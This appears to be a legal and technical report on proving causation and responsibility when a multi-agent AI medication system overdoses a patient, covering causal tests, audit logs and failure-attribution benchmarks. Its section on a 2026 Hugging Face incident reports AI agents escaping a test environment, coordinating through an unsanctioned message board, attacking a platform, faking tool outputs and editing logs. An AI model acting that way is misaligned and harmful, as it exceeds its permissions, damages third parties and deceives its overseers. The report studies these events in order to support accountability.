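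Holding variables fixed matters most in preemption. In the earlier variation, a first order, based on the old table but with the right units, empties the syringe before a second order with the unit error arrives. With the current table, the first order would have delivered 5 mg and left 45 mg for the second to deliver, so the old table fails the but-for test. But the second order actually delivered nothing. If we hold that fixed and correct the table, the patient receives only 5 mg, so the old table is a cause. Nothing we could hold fixed would make the injury depend on the unit error, so the fine-tuner is not responsible for a cause. This matches the Anglo-American rule on preemption.

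### NESS as a computation

The NESS test is simpler to state, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that it lacks a clear definition of when a set of events is "sufficient". In *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* (2026), Pisano, Prakken and Sartor supply a definition, and they have built software that applies it. They write causal knowledge as rules that can have exceptions, because they think Halpern and Pearl's equations treat causal laws too much like strict deductions. The program finds every "explanation" of the harm, meaning a minimal set of arguments that supports the conclusion that the harm occurred. A fact is a NESS cause if denying it, perhaps together with other changes, defeats at least one explanation. It is a but-for cause if no explanation remains when it is denied.

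The overdose has two explanations. One involves the old table and the other the unit error, and both require that the checker raised no alert. Ruling out either error defeats only the explanation that includes it, but both fail if the checker did raise an alert.

| Fact | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old table | Fails | Part of a cause | Passes |
| Unit error | Fails | Part of a cause | Passes |
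| Silent checker | Passes | Cause | Passes |

Du and Chen prove that the last two columns always agree in this way when the model is monotone, meaning that adding another failure can never prevent the harm. Dosing errors can violate this condition, because a table value ten times too high and a misreading ten times too low would cancel out. An investigator who assumed a monotone model would then be wrong.

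Pisano and colleagues treat a NESS cause as legally relevant unless a defence applies, and take the defences from Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test. One defence applies when the victim would have suffered the same harm if nobody had breached a duty. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires merged and destroyed a property, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that the railway would escape liability for its fire if it proved that the other had a natural origin. The old table's supplier can't use this defence because the unit error is also someone's breach, but could if the error were nobody's fault.

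The formal version of this defence is too broad because it applies whenever any innocent fact was also a NESS cause. The nurse innocently started the pump, and that was a NESS cause of the injury, so the defence would excuse all three suppliers. It must also require that the harm would have occurred without anyone's wrongful conduct.

### The choice of variables

A formal definition identifies a cause only within a particular model, so people can still disagree about causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as a strength because it moves the argument to which model better represents the world. The dosing case shows how much the choice of model can affect what counts as a cause.

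Suppose the fine-tuner's expert adds a variable B, which is 1 when the dosing model misreads the units and the table is current. B was actually 0 because the table was old. The expert rewrites the injury as H = C × max(T, B), which gives the same result as the original equation for every combination of errors. But the expert can now hold B at 0 and correct the table, and the injury does not occur. The old table therefore becomes a cause by itself, and the unit error is no longer part of any cause.

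Halpern makes the same change to the forest fire and defends it by arguing that the extra variable shows which details of the fire the modeller cares about. In litigation, an expert could easily add such a variable to exclude a defendant as a cause. The retrieval agent's supplier could add the opposite variable and blame only the fine-tuner, so a court should ask each expert what physical or computational event every variable stands for. Nothing in the dosing system corresponds to B, because the model multiplied two numbers once and both were wrong.

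Unequal contributions raise a different problem. In Halpern's example, company A discharges 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B discharges 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have discharged some intermediate amount, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100 kg. Halpern says that in law one typically wants to count B as a contributor, and questions whether that should depend on what A could have done.

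The calculation is also less practical for larger systems, because the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. In Du and Chen's tests, an exact search took 62 seconds with 14 candidate causes, and the time roughly doubled with each one added. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days. The method in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) instead samples combinations at random and produces a graded score. It is much faster, but it can miss a cause that only a rare combination would reveal.

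### Degrees of responsibility

Both the checker's silence and the old table count as causes under NESS, but the injury depended on them in different ways. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure this dependence with a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given fact. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote has a degree of 1.

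The checker's silence has a degree of 1, because the injury already depended on it. The old table has a degree of 1/2, because the investigator must correct the unit error before the table makes a difference. The unit error also has a degree of 1/2. In the earlier example of twenty agents that each add 1 mg, seven additions must be removed before the next one is decisive, so each agent has a degree of 1/8.

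These numbers are not shares of the damage. They add up to 2 in the dosing case and 2.5 in the twenty-agent case, and a court that multiplied them by the £900,000 loss would award too much. (Shapley values, which come up later under the division of damages, do add up to the whole.)

Two audit designs from 2026 use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition but differ on whether the degrees carry over to it. Du and Chen say the degrees carry over, and their system, Audita, divides 1 by the sum of the number of facts in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue in *HANSARD*, a design for recording and investigating what groups of agents do, that the degrees no longer apply, because N counts variables moved away from their actual values and the modified definition moves only the suspected cause. They report the number of agents held fixed as a separate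 measure.

Audita has the stronger argument. HANSARD is right that the old formula can't be used unchanged, but Audita uses a version for the modified definition that had already been published in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017). Halpern co-wrote both versions, and they give the same results here: 1/(1 + 0) = 1 for the checker's silence and 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2 for each upstream error.

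When the facts are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities and call the result the degree of blame. Suppose that, given the logs, there is a 40 per cent chance that the dosing model misread the units, and everything else is certain. The fine-tuner's degree of blame is then 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. This figure would be of little use to an English civil court, because it combines the chance that the error happened with a measure of the error's importance, and the law treats the two separately.

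### What to compare the failure with

Every calculation so far changed a failure into correct behaviour. Many technical methods instead take the component out and see what happens, which answers a different question. Assume that the dosing model can't produce an order without a table, and that orders go through unless the checker objects:

| Component | Result of removing it | Result of correcting its error |
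|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | No order, no injury | 50 mg, injury |
| Dosing model | No order, no injury | 50 mg, injury |
| Checking agent | 50 mg, injury | Order blocked, no injury |

The two columns give opposite answers for all three components. Removing whole components makes the two upstream ones look decisive and the failed safety check look irrelevant, because a checker that flags nothing has the same effect as no checker. The but-for test removes only the breach, so the right-hand column is the relevant one.

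HANSARD uses removal. An investigator suppresses an agent in a replay, and the rest of the system runs as if that agent had sent nothing. Audita is better suited to omissions because it has a variable for each message that an agent had a duty to send and didn't, so the investigator can ask what would have happened if the checker had sent its alert. But messages that agents did send are only present or absent in Audita's model, so the old table is compared with no table. To match the legal question, someone would need to add the current table as a third possibility.

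*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) replaces inputs with a "neutral" value chosen to have as little effect as possible, such as black for a pixel in an image classifier. This works well for finding which obstacle made a self-driving car crash, but a dosing table has no neutral value, because every value other than the right one is wrong.

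Replay methods differ in the same way. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the same agent act again from a given step, whereas an earlier system, AgenTracer, substitutes a correct action. Rerunning an agent tests whether its error was due to chance, while substituting a correct action is closer to testing whether its supplier was careful. Because the retrieval agent's supplier had never loaded the new table, rerunning that agent would return the old table every time and show no effect.

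The law compares the actual output with what a carefully trained model would have produced, which may not be a correct output. A careful fine-tuner would have found and removed the 200 faulty orders among the 4,000 samples, but the resulting model might still have misread the units on this order, perhaps because the base model was already prone to that mistake. If so, the breach did not cause the unit error, and the claim against the fine-tuner fails under both NESS and the but-for test. The patient needs evidence about what a carefully trained model would have done, and that evidence will usually be statistical.

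### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. Some statisticians call it the probability of causation. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) uses the example of a patient who took a drug, suffered a side effect and must prove that the side effect would not have happened without the drug. In the case of the misread units, the outcome is the misreading and the suspected cause is the careless fine-tuning.

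Applying this measure directly to the old table and the injury would not help. With every fact known, the probability that the old table was necessary is zero, because the unit error would have led to the injury anyway. The measure is a graded but-for test, so it fails here for the same reason that test does. It can still help with the earlier link, between a company's breach and its own component's error.

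Suppose an expert gives the same 1,000 test orders to both models. The fine-tuned model misreads the units in 8 of them and the base model in 3. The base model would have made at most 3 of the fine-tuned model's 8 errors, and none of them if its own errors were all on other orders. So between 5 and 8 of the 8 errors would not have happened with the base model, and the probability of necessity for a typical error is between 5/8 (0.625) and 1.

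The general formula uses the relative risk (RR), the rate of the outcome with the suspected cause divided by the rate without it. If nothing else differs systematically between the two groups (no confounding), the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if RR is below 1. The upper bound is the chance of avoiding the outcome without the cause divided by the chance of suffering it with the cause, capped at 1. For rare errors, the upper bound is always 1. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) derives these bounds and calls them the best available inference without further information or assumptions.

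The lower bound exceeds 0.5 exactly when RR exceeds 2. This explains the "doubling of risk" rule, under which some English and American courts have accepted a relative risk above 2 as proof of causation on the balance of probabilities. In the example, RR is 8/3 (about 2.7), so the claimant succeeds on this link.

If the base model had made 5 errors instead of 3, RR would be 1.6 and the lower bound 0.375. The probability that the fine-tuning caused the error could then be anywhere from 0.375 to 1. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that a defendant therefore can't use a lower bound below 0.5 to show that the fine-tuning probably did not cause the error. A claimant with no other evidence would still lose, but only because the claimant has the burden of proof.

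The bound becomes an exact figure if the suspected cause never prevents the outcome. Asbestos dust does not protect anyone from mesothelioma, so it was reasonable to treat the 15 per cent in *Sienkiewicz* (1 − 1/1.18) as the actual probability. Fine-tuning, however, can correct some errors while introducing others. An expert who presents 0.375 as the probability that the fine-tuning was responsible has assumed, probably without saying so, that it corrected no errors.

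The claimant's 0.625 is weak too, because it rests on only eight errors and three errors. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.7 to 10. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports an argument that the lower end of this interval should exceed 2. At the same error rates, 10,000 test orders per model would not achieve that, but 100,000 would give a lower end of about 2.3. Medical researchers could rarely afford a study of that size, but testing software on that scale may require only computing time.

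The base model is also an imperfect comparison, because a careful company would still have fine-tuned it. The lower bound would rise to 0.875 if a model trained on the 3,800 sound orders made 1 error in 1,000, and fall to 0.25 if it made 6. An expert with access to the training data should retrain the model on those orders and measure its error rate.

Further information about the incident can narrow the range, as *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) shows for medical data. Suppose the base model's 5 errors were all on children's orders, while the fine-tuned model's 8 were split equally between adults and children. For an adult patient, the base model's error rate is zero and the probability of necessity is 1. For a child, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the base model and the lower bound is zero. The overall figure of 0.375 describes neither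 patient. (With so few errors, an expert would want many more tests before relying on the split.)

### Random sampling

An expert can give the exact order from the incident to two different models, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. If each model always produces the same output from the same input, an error rate of 8 in 1,000 means that the fine-tuned model always misreads the same eight orders. One run of a carefully trained model on the order from the incident then shows whether that model would have misread it too.

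However, language models usually generate text partly at random, so 8 in 1,000 could mean that every order has a 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong. If the expert reruns the order, the carefully trained model will almost certainly get it right, but so will the fine-tuned model that made the mistake. To compare the models fairly, the expert needs to use the same random draws for both and change only the training.

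Gumbel-max sampling is one way to do this. For each possible word, the program takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it and adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the word with the highest total. This selects each word with exactly the probability the model gives it, while keeping the randomness separate from the model. The expert can work out which random numbers are consistent with the recorded error, then keep those numbers and substitute the other model's probabilities. Using the same random numbers for both models is called coupling their noise.

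Suppose the only choice is between "micrograms" and "milligrams". The fine-tuned model, with an error rate of 8 in 1,000, writes "milligrams" if the random number for that word exceeds the one for "micrograms" by more than ln(0.992/0.008), or 4.82. For a base model with an error rate of 3 in 1,000, the threshold is 5.81. Any random numbers that make the base model fail therefore also make the fine-tuned model fail, so 3/8 of the fine-tuned model's errors would have happened with the base model too. The probability of necessity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625, which equals the lower bound.

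Other assumptions about the luck fit the same error rates equally well:

| Assumption | Base model errs in 3 of 1,000 | Base model errs in 5 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same luck for both models (Gumbel-max) | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Fresh, independent luck for the base model | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Base model errs only when the fine-tuned model would not | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the claimant wins under any assumption. In the right-hand column, the claimant loses with shared luck and wins easily with fresh luck. Testing error rates cannot show which assumption is correct.

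Under Gumbel-max coupling, if a change in the model makes the recorded word more likely relative to some alternative, the result never switches to that alternative. This is a reason to use the coupling, since it fits most people's idea of "the same luck", but the coupling is still an assumption. The real program may have used one random number between 0 and 1 to pick from a list of words. Rerunning it with the same number could then give an answer that depends on the order of the list, and it is hard to see why liability should depend on that.

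Using the same random numbers in two runs is also difficult in practice. *Causal Agent Replay* acknowledges that this is hard once the runs have diverged into different text. Audita can reproduce a run exactly only with fixed model weights, recorded seeds (the starting values for the random numbers) and one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Otherwise it relies on repeated runs and reports a cause only if the harm becomes sufficiently less frequent. By its formula, detecting a drop from 8 errors in 1,000 to 3 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 350,000 runs of each version. Those runs would measure the two rates precisely but would not change the table above.

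Repeated runs are more useful when they use the order from the incident. Suppose the fine-tuned model misreads that order in 900 of 1,000 runs, perhaps because the order's wording resembles the faulty samples. A carefully trained model misreads it in 10 of 1,000. The lower bound is then 1 − 10/900, or about 0.99, and the assumption about luck hardly matters. An expert can run this test only if someone has kept the exact order, the model version and the settings.

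## What can the logs of a multi-agent system prove?

An expert who wants to rerun the dosing order with the current table needs a full trace of the original run. The trace would include the messages, tool calls and outputs, anything an agent wrote to memory, which agent delegated each task to which, the version of each model and the random seeds. Suppliers mostly keep logs to fix faults in their own products, so several companies would probably hold different parts of the dosing system's trace.

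### What each company records

The orchestrator's log comes closest to a full trace because most messages pass through it:

| Step | Orchestrator's log | Details that others hold, if anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for a 50 kg patient | What the nurse's screen showed (hospital) |
| 2 | Table giving 1,000 micrograms per kg | When the agent last updated its tables (retrieval agent's supplier) |
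| 3 | Order for 50,000 mg | Model version, settings and seed (fine-tuner) |
| 4 | Order sent for checking, no alert back | What the checking agent did with the order (its supplier) |
| 5 | Order sent to the pump | Amount delivered (hospital) |

The gap in step 4 matters most. We know that the checking agent received the order and returned nothing, but an investigator with only the orchestrator's log could not rule out that the order never arrived, or that the agent sent an alert and the orchestrator lost it. If the orchestrator lost an alert, the but-for cause of the injury would be a fault in the orchestrator, whose supplier nobody has accused.

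*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log format that has separate fields, for each action, for what the agent proposed, which safety checks ran and their verdicts, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed. Three more fields cover the sources the agent used, the software versions and who delegated the task. An empty verdict field would distinguish a check that never finished from one that approved the action. Separate fields also make logs easier to search. When the researchers searched an ordinary text log for one safety check, they got 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search by field returned only that one.

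Combining logs from several companies is harder. Sardianos and colleagues note that two common standards for connecting agents offer little help. The Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, has no audit function, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to each other, supplies only an identifier for matching related messages.

The clocks used for different logs may also disagree. In the earlier variation where the checking agent's server crashed, a careful supplier would have needed ten minutes to restart it, and the nurse started the pump two minutes after the crash, according to the logs. If the supplier's clock was nine minutes fast, the crash really happened eleven minutes before the pump started. A careful supplier would have restarted the server in time, so the actual supplier's breach becomes a but-for cause.

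### Signatures and hash chains

Even if every company hands over its logs, a court may doubt them for several reasons, and engineers have a different remedy for each:

| Property | Doubt it answers | How engineers secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Did this company's agent really send the message? | Digital signatures |
| Integrity | Did someone change the record afterwards? | Hash chains |
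| Completeness | Did someone leave an entry out? | Sequence numbers |
| Replayability | Can an expert run the incident again? | Recorded seeds, model versions and tool responses |

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a particular message. If the retrieval agent's supplier signs everything the agent sends, the supplier will find it hard to deny that the agent sent the old table. But a thief could have used the key, and a signature does not show who authorised the agent to act. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the person who originally gave it.

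Hash chains protect a log's integrity. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and changing a single character of the data changes the code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes the recorded order from 50,000 mg to 5 mg, the altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tamper-evident logging by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain linking the entries exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry, because there was no later entry to check it against, but a combined hash for each batch of 100 entries caught those too. A company could also keep two internally consistent versions of its log and produce whichever suits it. In the tests, only publishing the batch hashes on a public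 blockchain exposed this, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Most of the test data was synthetic, but at anything near that price, a supplier would struggle to argue that tamper-evident logging was too expensive.

*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) combines signatures and hashes for agents that communicate through A2A. Its software turns selected messages and events into records, links the related ones, hashes the whole set and signs a receipt for it. An investigator can later check the records against the receipt without access to any company's live systems. The software also looks for contradictions, such as an agent using a capability that its published description doesn't mention.

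In 120 test runs with a planted problem, the software found the problem every time, and it raised no false alarms in 120 matching runs without one. These results are weaker than they look because the software had a rule designed to find each planted problem. The model also chose the same action in all 20 runs of each kind, so the 240 runs amount to 12 situations repeated 20 times. The researchers did not systematically tamper with finished records.

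A valid receipt does not prove that the software captured everything, that the records match what happened, or who was responsible. In the dosing case, the record of the old table would pass the integrity checks because it is genuine, even though the table was wrong. It would show what the patient needs to prove against the retrieval agent's supplier, but it would not explain the missing alert.

### Missing entries

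HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues whose replay method came up earlier, takes missing entries more seriously. Its starting point is that the suspects produce the record. It therefore puts independent recorders at five points that an agent must pass through to do anything:

- calling a model
- calling a tool
- sending a message to another agent
- writing to memory
- delegating a task

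The recorders are ordinary programs, not AI agents, and cannot follow instructions in the messages they record. They sign entries with keys kept in protected hardware and number the entries on each channel in order. Suppose the recorder between the checking agent and the orchestrator has entries 4,117 and 4,119 from the minute of the overdose, but not 4,118. Someone has removed the missing entry, which might have been the alert. If the numbers run without a gap and none of the entries is an alert, no alert passed along that channel, and the checking agent's supplier needs to explain why.

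This works only for channels that have a recorder. If the checking agent could also text alerts to a phone on the ward, a lost text would leave no gap in the numbers.

HANSARD deals with this partly through a readiness profile, which the deployer seals and publishes before the system starts work. The profile lists which channels have recorders, which are known not to, what the deployer will save for replays, and how long it will keep the records. A court could then distinguish evidence that nobody arranged to collect from evidence that has disappeared. If the hospital promised in its profile to record every alert and the records for that day are missing, it would have to explain why. If the profile didn't cover alerts, the criticism would be of how the hospital set up the system.

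Nobody has tested any of this. Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as an architecture, not a system, and do not know whether it would be practical in a busy deployment. The two working prototypes leave the problem of missing events unsolved. Alshammari and colleagues exclude events that nobody captured, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. So far, engineers have shown that they are much better at detecting changes to a log than at showing that nothing is missing from it.

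### Running the incident again

HANSARD saves the seeds and sampling settings, a hash identifying each model version, and every tool response, so the investigator can rerun the agents against the saved responses without sending orders to a real pump.

A company can save all this if it hosts its own model, but saving it is harder if another company hosts the model and can update it without notice. If the fine-tuner has replaced the dosing model since the incident, a replay tests the wrong model. Sardianos and colleagues would then make no claim about causation.

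Saved responses also stop being useful once a replay departs from the original run. With the current table and the right units, the order becomes 5 mg, but the pump's saved response records a delivery of 50 mg. The investigator has to work out separately what the pump would have done. This is easy for a pump but could be very hard for tools such as a web search or another company's agent.

HANSARD allows a claim of causation only when a replay supports a sealed log with proof of completeness. It allows investigators to name a responsible party only if independent recorders in separate organisations agree. An English civil court could accept less. If an ordinary log records that the retrieval agent sent the old table, and nobody disputes it, the court could find on the balance of probabilities that the agent did so. Some causal claims need no replay, since multiplying 1,000 micrograms by 50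 shows that the old table alone gives 50 mg. The stricter rules make more sense where a party has a motive to falsify the log, or where the component is a language model whose response to a different input nobody can work out by hand.

### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the dosing model wrote, "The table gives a high dose, so I have double-checked the units." That sentence would be weak evidence for the fine-tuner. The model produced it the same way it produced the dose, and it does not show that the model checked the units or that a check would have changed the order. Sardianos and colleagues cite research showing that models' explanations can fail to reflect what determined their behaviour, and that training a model against a monitor can make its written reasoning even less reliable.

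HANSARD therefore keeps the reasoning as something to be explained but does not treat it as a cause. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

This does little harm to the patient's case. The unit error is clear from the order, because 50,000 mg is exactly a thousand times the dose that the old table and the patient's weight should have produced. An expert who doubts that can give the model the same table in milligrams and see whether the dose changes. The patient also doesn't have to prove why an agent acted as it did, because the issue is what difference the companies' breaches made.

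### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but many communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

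The investigators established from the logs that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. They could also trace delegation between agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

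Agents on the board chose their own names, so the investigators tried to identify who wrote a message by searching the transcripts for the action that had posted it. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. With these, METR could find the author of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI later found 6 with a more detailed search. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and the investigators estimated that the agents in it were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

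When nobody has numbered the entries, a useful way to check completeness is to take a sample from one record and look for each item in another. Without this check, the investigators might not have known how much the first set left out. For the same reason, a claimant who receives logs from a defendant should ask for two overlapping records.

Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset during the test. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. One event still appeared to come before the board existed, probably because of an error in the data. Such an error could matter a great deal in a preemption case, where liability depends on which cause took effect first.

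Some of the records were also false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool outputs that agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler fakes. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents edited some logs they could access, but the investigators saw no agent succeed in editing the source of the transcripts. A hash chain would not have exposed the fake outputs, because they were false before they were recorded. A recorder of the kind HANSARD proposes might have exposed them, if the agents could not access it.

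The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed much.

The investigators were less sure why the agents acted. They relied largely on the agents' written reasoning to conclude that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

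The investigators also could not rerun the incident, or put the main model in the same situation with one thing changed, because OpenAI had withdrawn the internal research model after the attack. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use it.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters that normally limit what GPT-5.6 Sol can do so that it could run cybersecurity tests. Whether those filters would have prevented the attack is the question of most interest to a court, but it was outside the scope of METR's investigation. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI has published its own reconstruction, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and outside advisers checked its key findings.

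### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to OpenAI's decisions, not to any agent. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack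 that its agents had escaped from the test environment.

These are allegations, and according to Boone, OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. But an advantage of the state's approach is that it does not require showing which of the 700 agents made a difference, since removing any one of them might well have changed nothing.

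However, foreseeability does not establish cause in fact, because a foreseeable attack can still succeed against good monitoring. If OpenAI disputes the point, the most valuable evidence may be the company's monitoring records, which could show what the early signs were, who saw them and how much time was left to act. The agents' transcripts would be less useful for this. In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

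### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 will require the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 will put a similar duty on the deployer. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection for the logs.

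None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. If the hospital were in the EU, the dosing system would probably belong to the later group, so the Act would not yet require anyone to keep the system's logs.

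Even after 2028, the patient could find gaps in the logs. Sardianos and colleagues object that the duties assume an operator that controls its own logs, whereas in a system like this one no party holds the whole record. They also consider six months short compared with how long litigation takes. They suggest keeping the hashes for years, which costs little, even if the companies delete the logs sooner. The hashes could then prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but they could not restore a log that everyone had deleted.

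### The log as the main evidence

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts treat the interaction log as the primary evidence when an AI agent causes harm. The log would cover user inputs, agent outputs, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and changes in the system's state. Yao writes mainly about American tort law and wants courts to ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
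2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act, without confirmation?

Logs work well as evidence in a dispute between a user and a developer. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would show what he had asked for and whether the agent had sought his approval for the expense.

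In the dosing case, the four questions are easy to answer, but the answers are less useful. The nurse asked for a dose, the chain from request to pump is unbroken, and every component did the kind of task it had permission to do. Giving a sedative is irreversible, and the nurse's confirmation meant little because the screen showed no figure. Those two facts make a good argument against whoever designed the screen. But because the questions concern what the user authorised, the answers do not distinguish the effect of the old table from that of the unit error, or explain why the check stayed silent. To compare the suppliers, a court would still need the counterfactual reasoning that Yao hopes to avoid by looking at the interaction instead of the whole computation.

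The proposal also assumes better logs than courts are likely to get. The second question can depend on the subgoals an agent declares, which are its own account of its plan. A court could rely on the agent's tool calls instead, but those may be false too, as in the 96 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Yao would require tamper-evident logs, which would still not show an event that nobody recorded.

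When logs are missing or self-serving, Yao would let courts draw an inference against the party that controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to it. That is fair when one company ran the whole system. But in the dosing case, the checking agent's supplier and the orchestrator's supplier each controlled one end of the channel where an alert might have disappeared. If neither kept a usable record, a judge would first have to decide which of them the inference should count against.

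## Can the agent that caused the harm be identified from the record?

A complete and accurate log would show the patient's lawyers what every agent did, but someone would still have to work out which of those actions caused the injury. Engineers call this task failure attribution. They mostly do it to find bugs, and because the logs are long, they often ask a language model to read them. In the usual form of the task, the model receives the log of a failed run and has to name the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took that step.

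This is close to the but-for test. The main difference is that the benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) require exactly one culprit per case, even if there were several or none.

### What the benchmarks count as the cause

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the definition as a calculation. Each step is corrected in turn, and the rest of the run unfolds from there. The step is marked 1 if the run now succeeds and 0 if it still fails, and the failure is attributed to the earliest step marked 1. In the dosing case, the old table and the unit error each get 0, and the silent check gets 1. The label therefore identifies the checking agent and leaves out both suppliers whose errors produced the overdose, as a strict but-for test does.

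Now suppose that the dosing model had read the units correctly and only the table was wrong. Correcting either the table or the check would have saved the patient, so English and American courts would treat both breaches as causes. Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, uses the earliest-step rule, so its label would go to the retrieval agent. TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen, Wang and colleagues presented in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), treats an error as recoverable for as long as a later component has the job of catching it, so its label would go to the checking agent. Correctly applied, the two rules would assign the error to different companies on the same facts.

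*LongRCA Bench* (2026) lists benchmarks with other targets. One's target is the earliest critical failure from which the agent never recovers, and another separately marks the first visible sign of trouble.

Sometimes no single correction would prevent the failure. If the dosing system had no checking agent, the old table and the unit error would both get 0, and the usual definition would give no answer. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. The choice depends heavily on how the failure is measured. If it is measured by the size of the order, the dosing model looks far worse, because correcting the units cuts the order from 50,000 mg to 50 mg, while correcting the table cuts it only to 5,000 mg. If it is measured by what the patient receives, neither correction makes any difference.

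Runs often contain several errors. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports an average of 2.0 errors per run in customer-service dialogues and 6.2 in web research. Only a third of the 391 errors were original, and the rest passed on or amplified an earlier error. People therefore understandably disagree about which error was decisive. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the same runs independently, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

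### How often the methods are right

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. When it appeared, the best methods identified 53.5 per cent of the agents and 14.2 per cent of the steps, as Du and Chen report. Scores have risen since then, but they depend on what the method is allowed to see:

| Test | Method | Log | Correct answer supplied? | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
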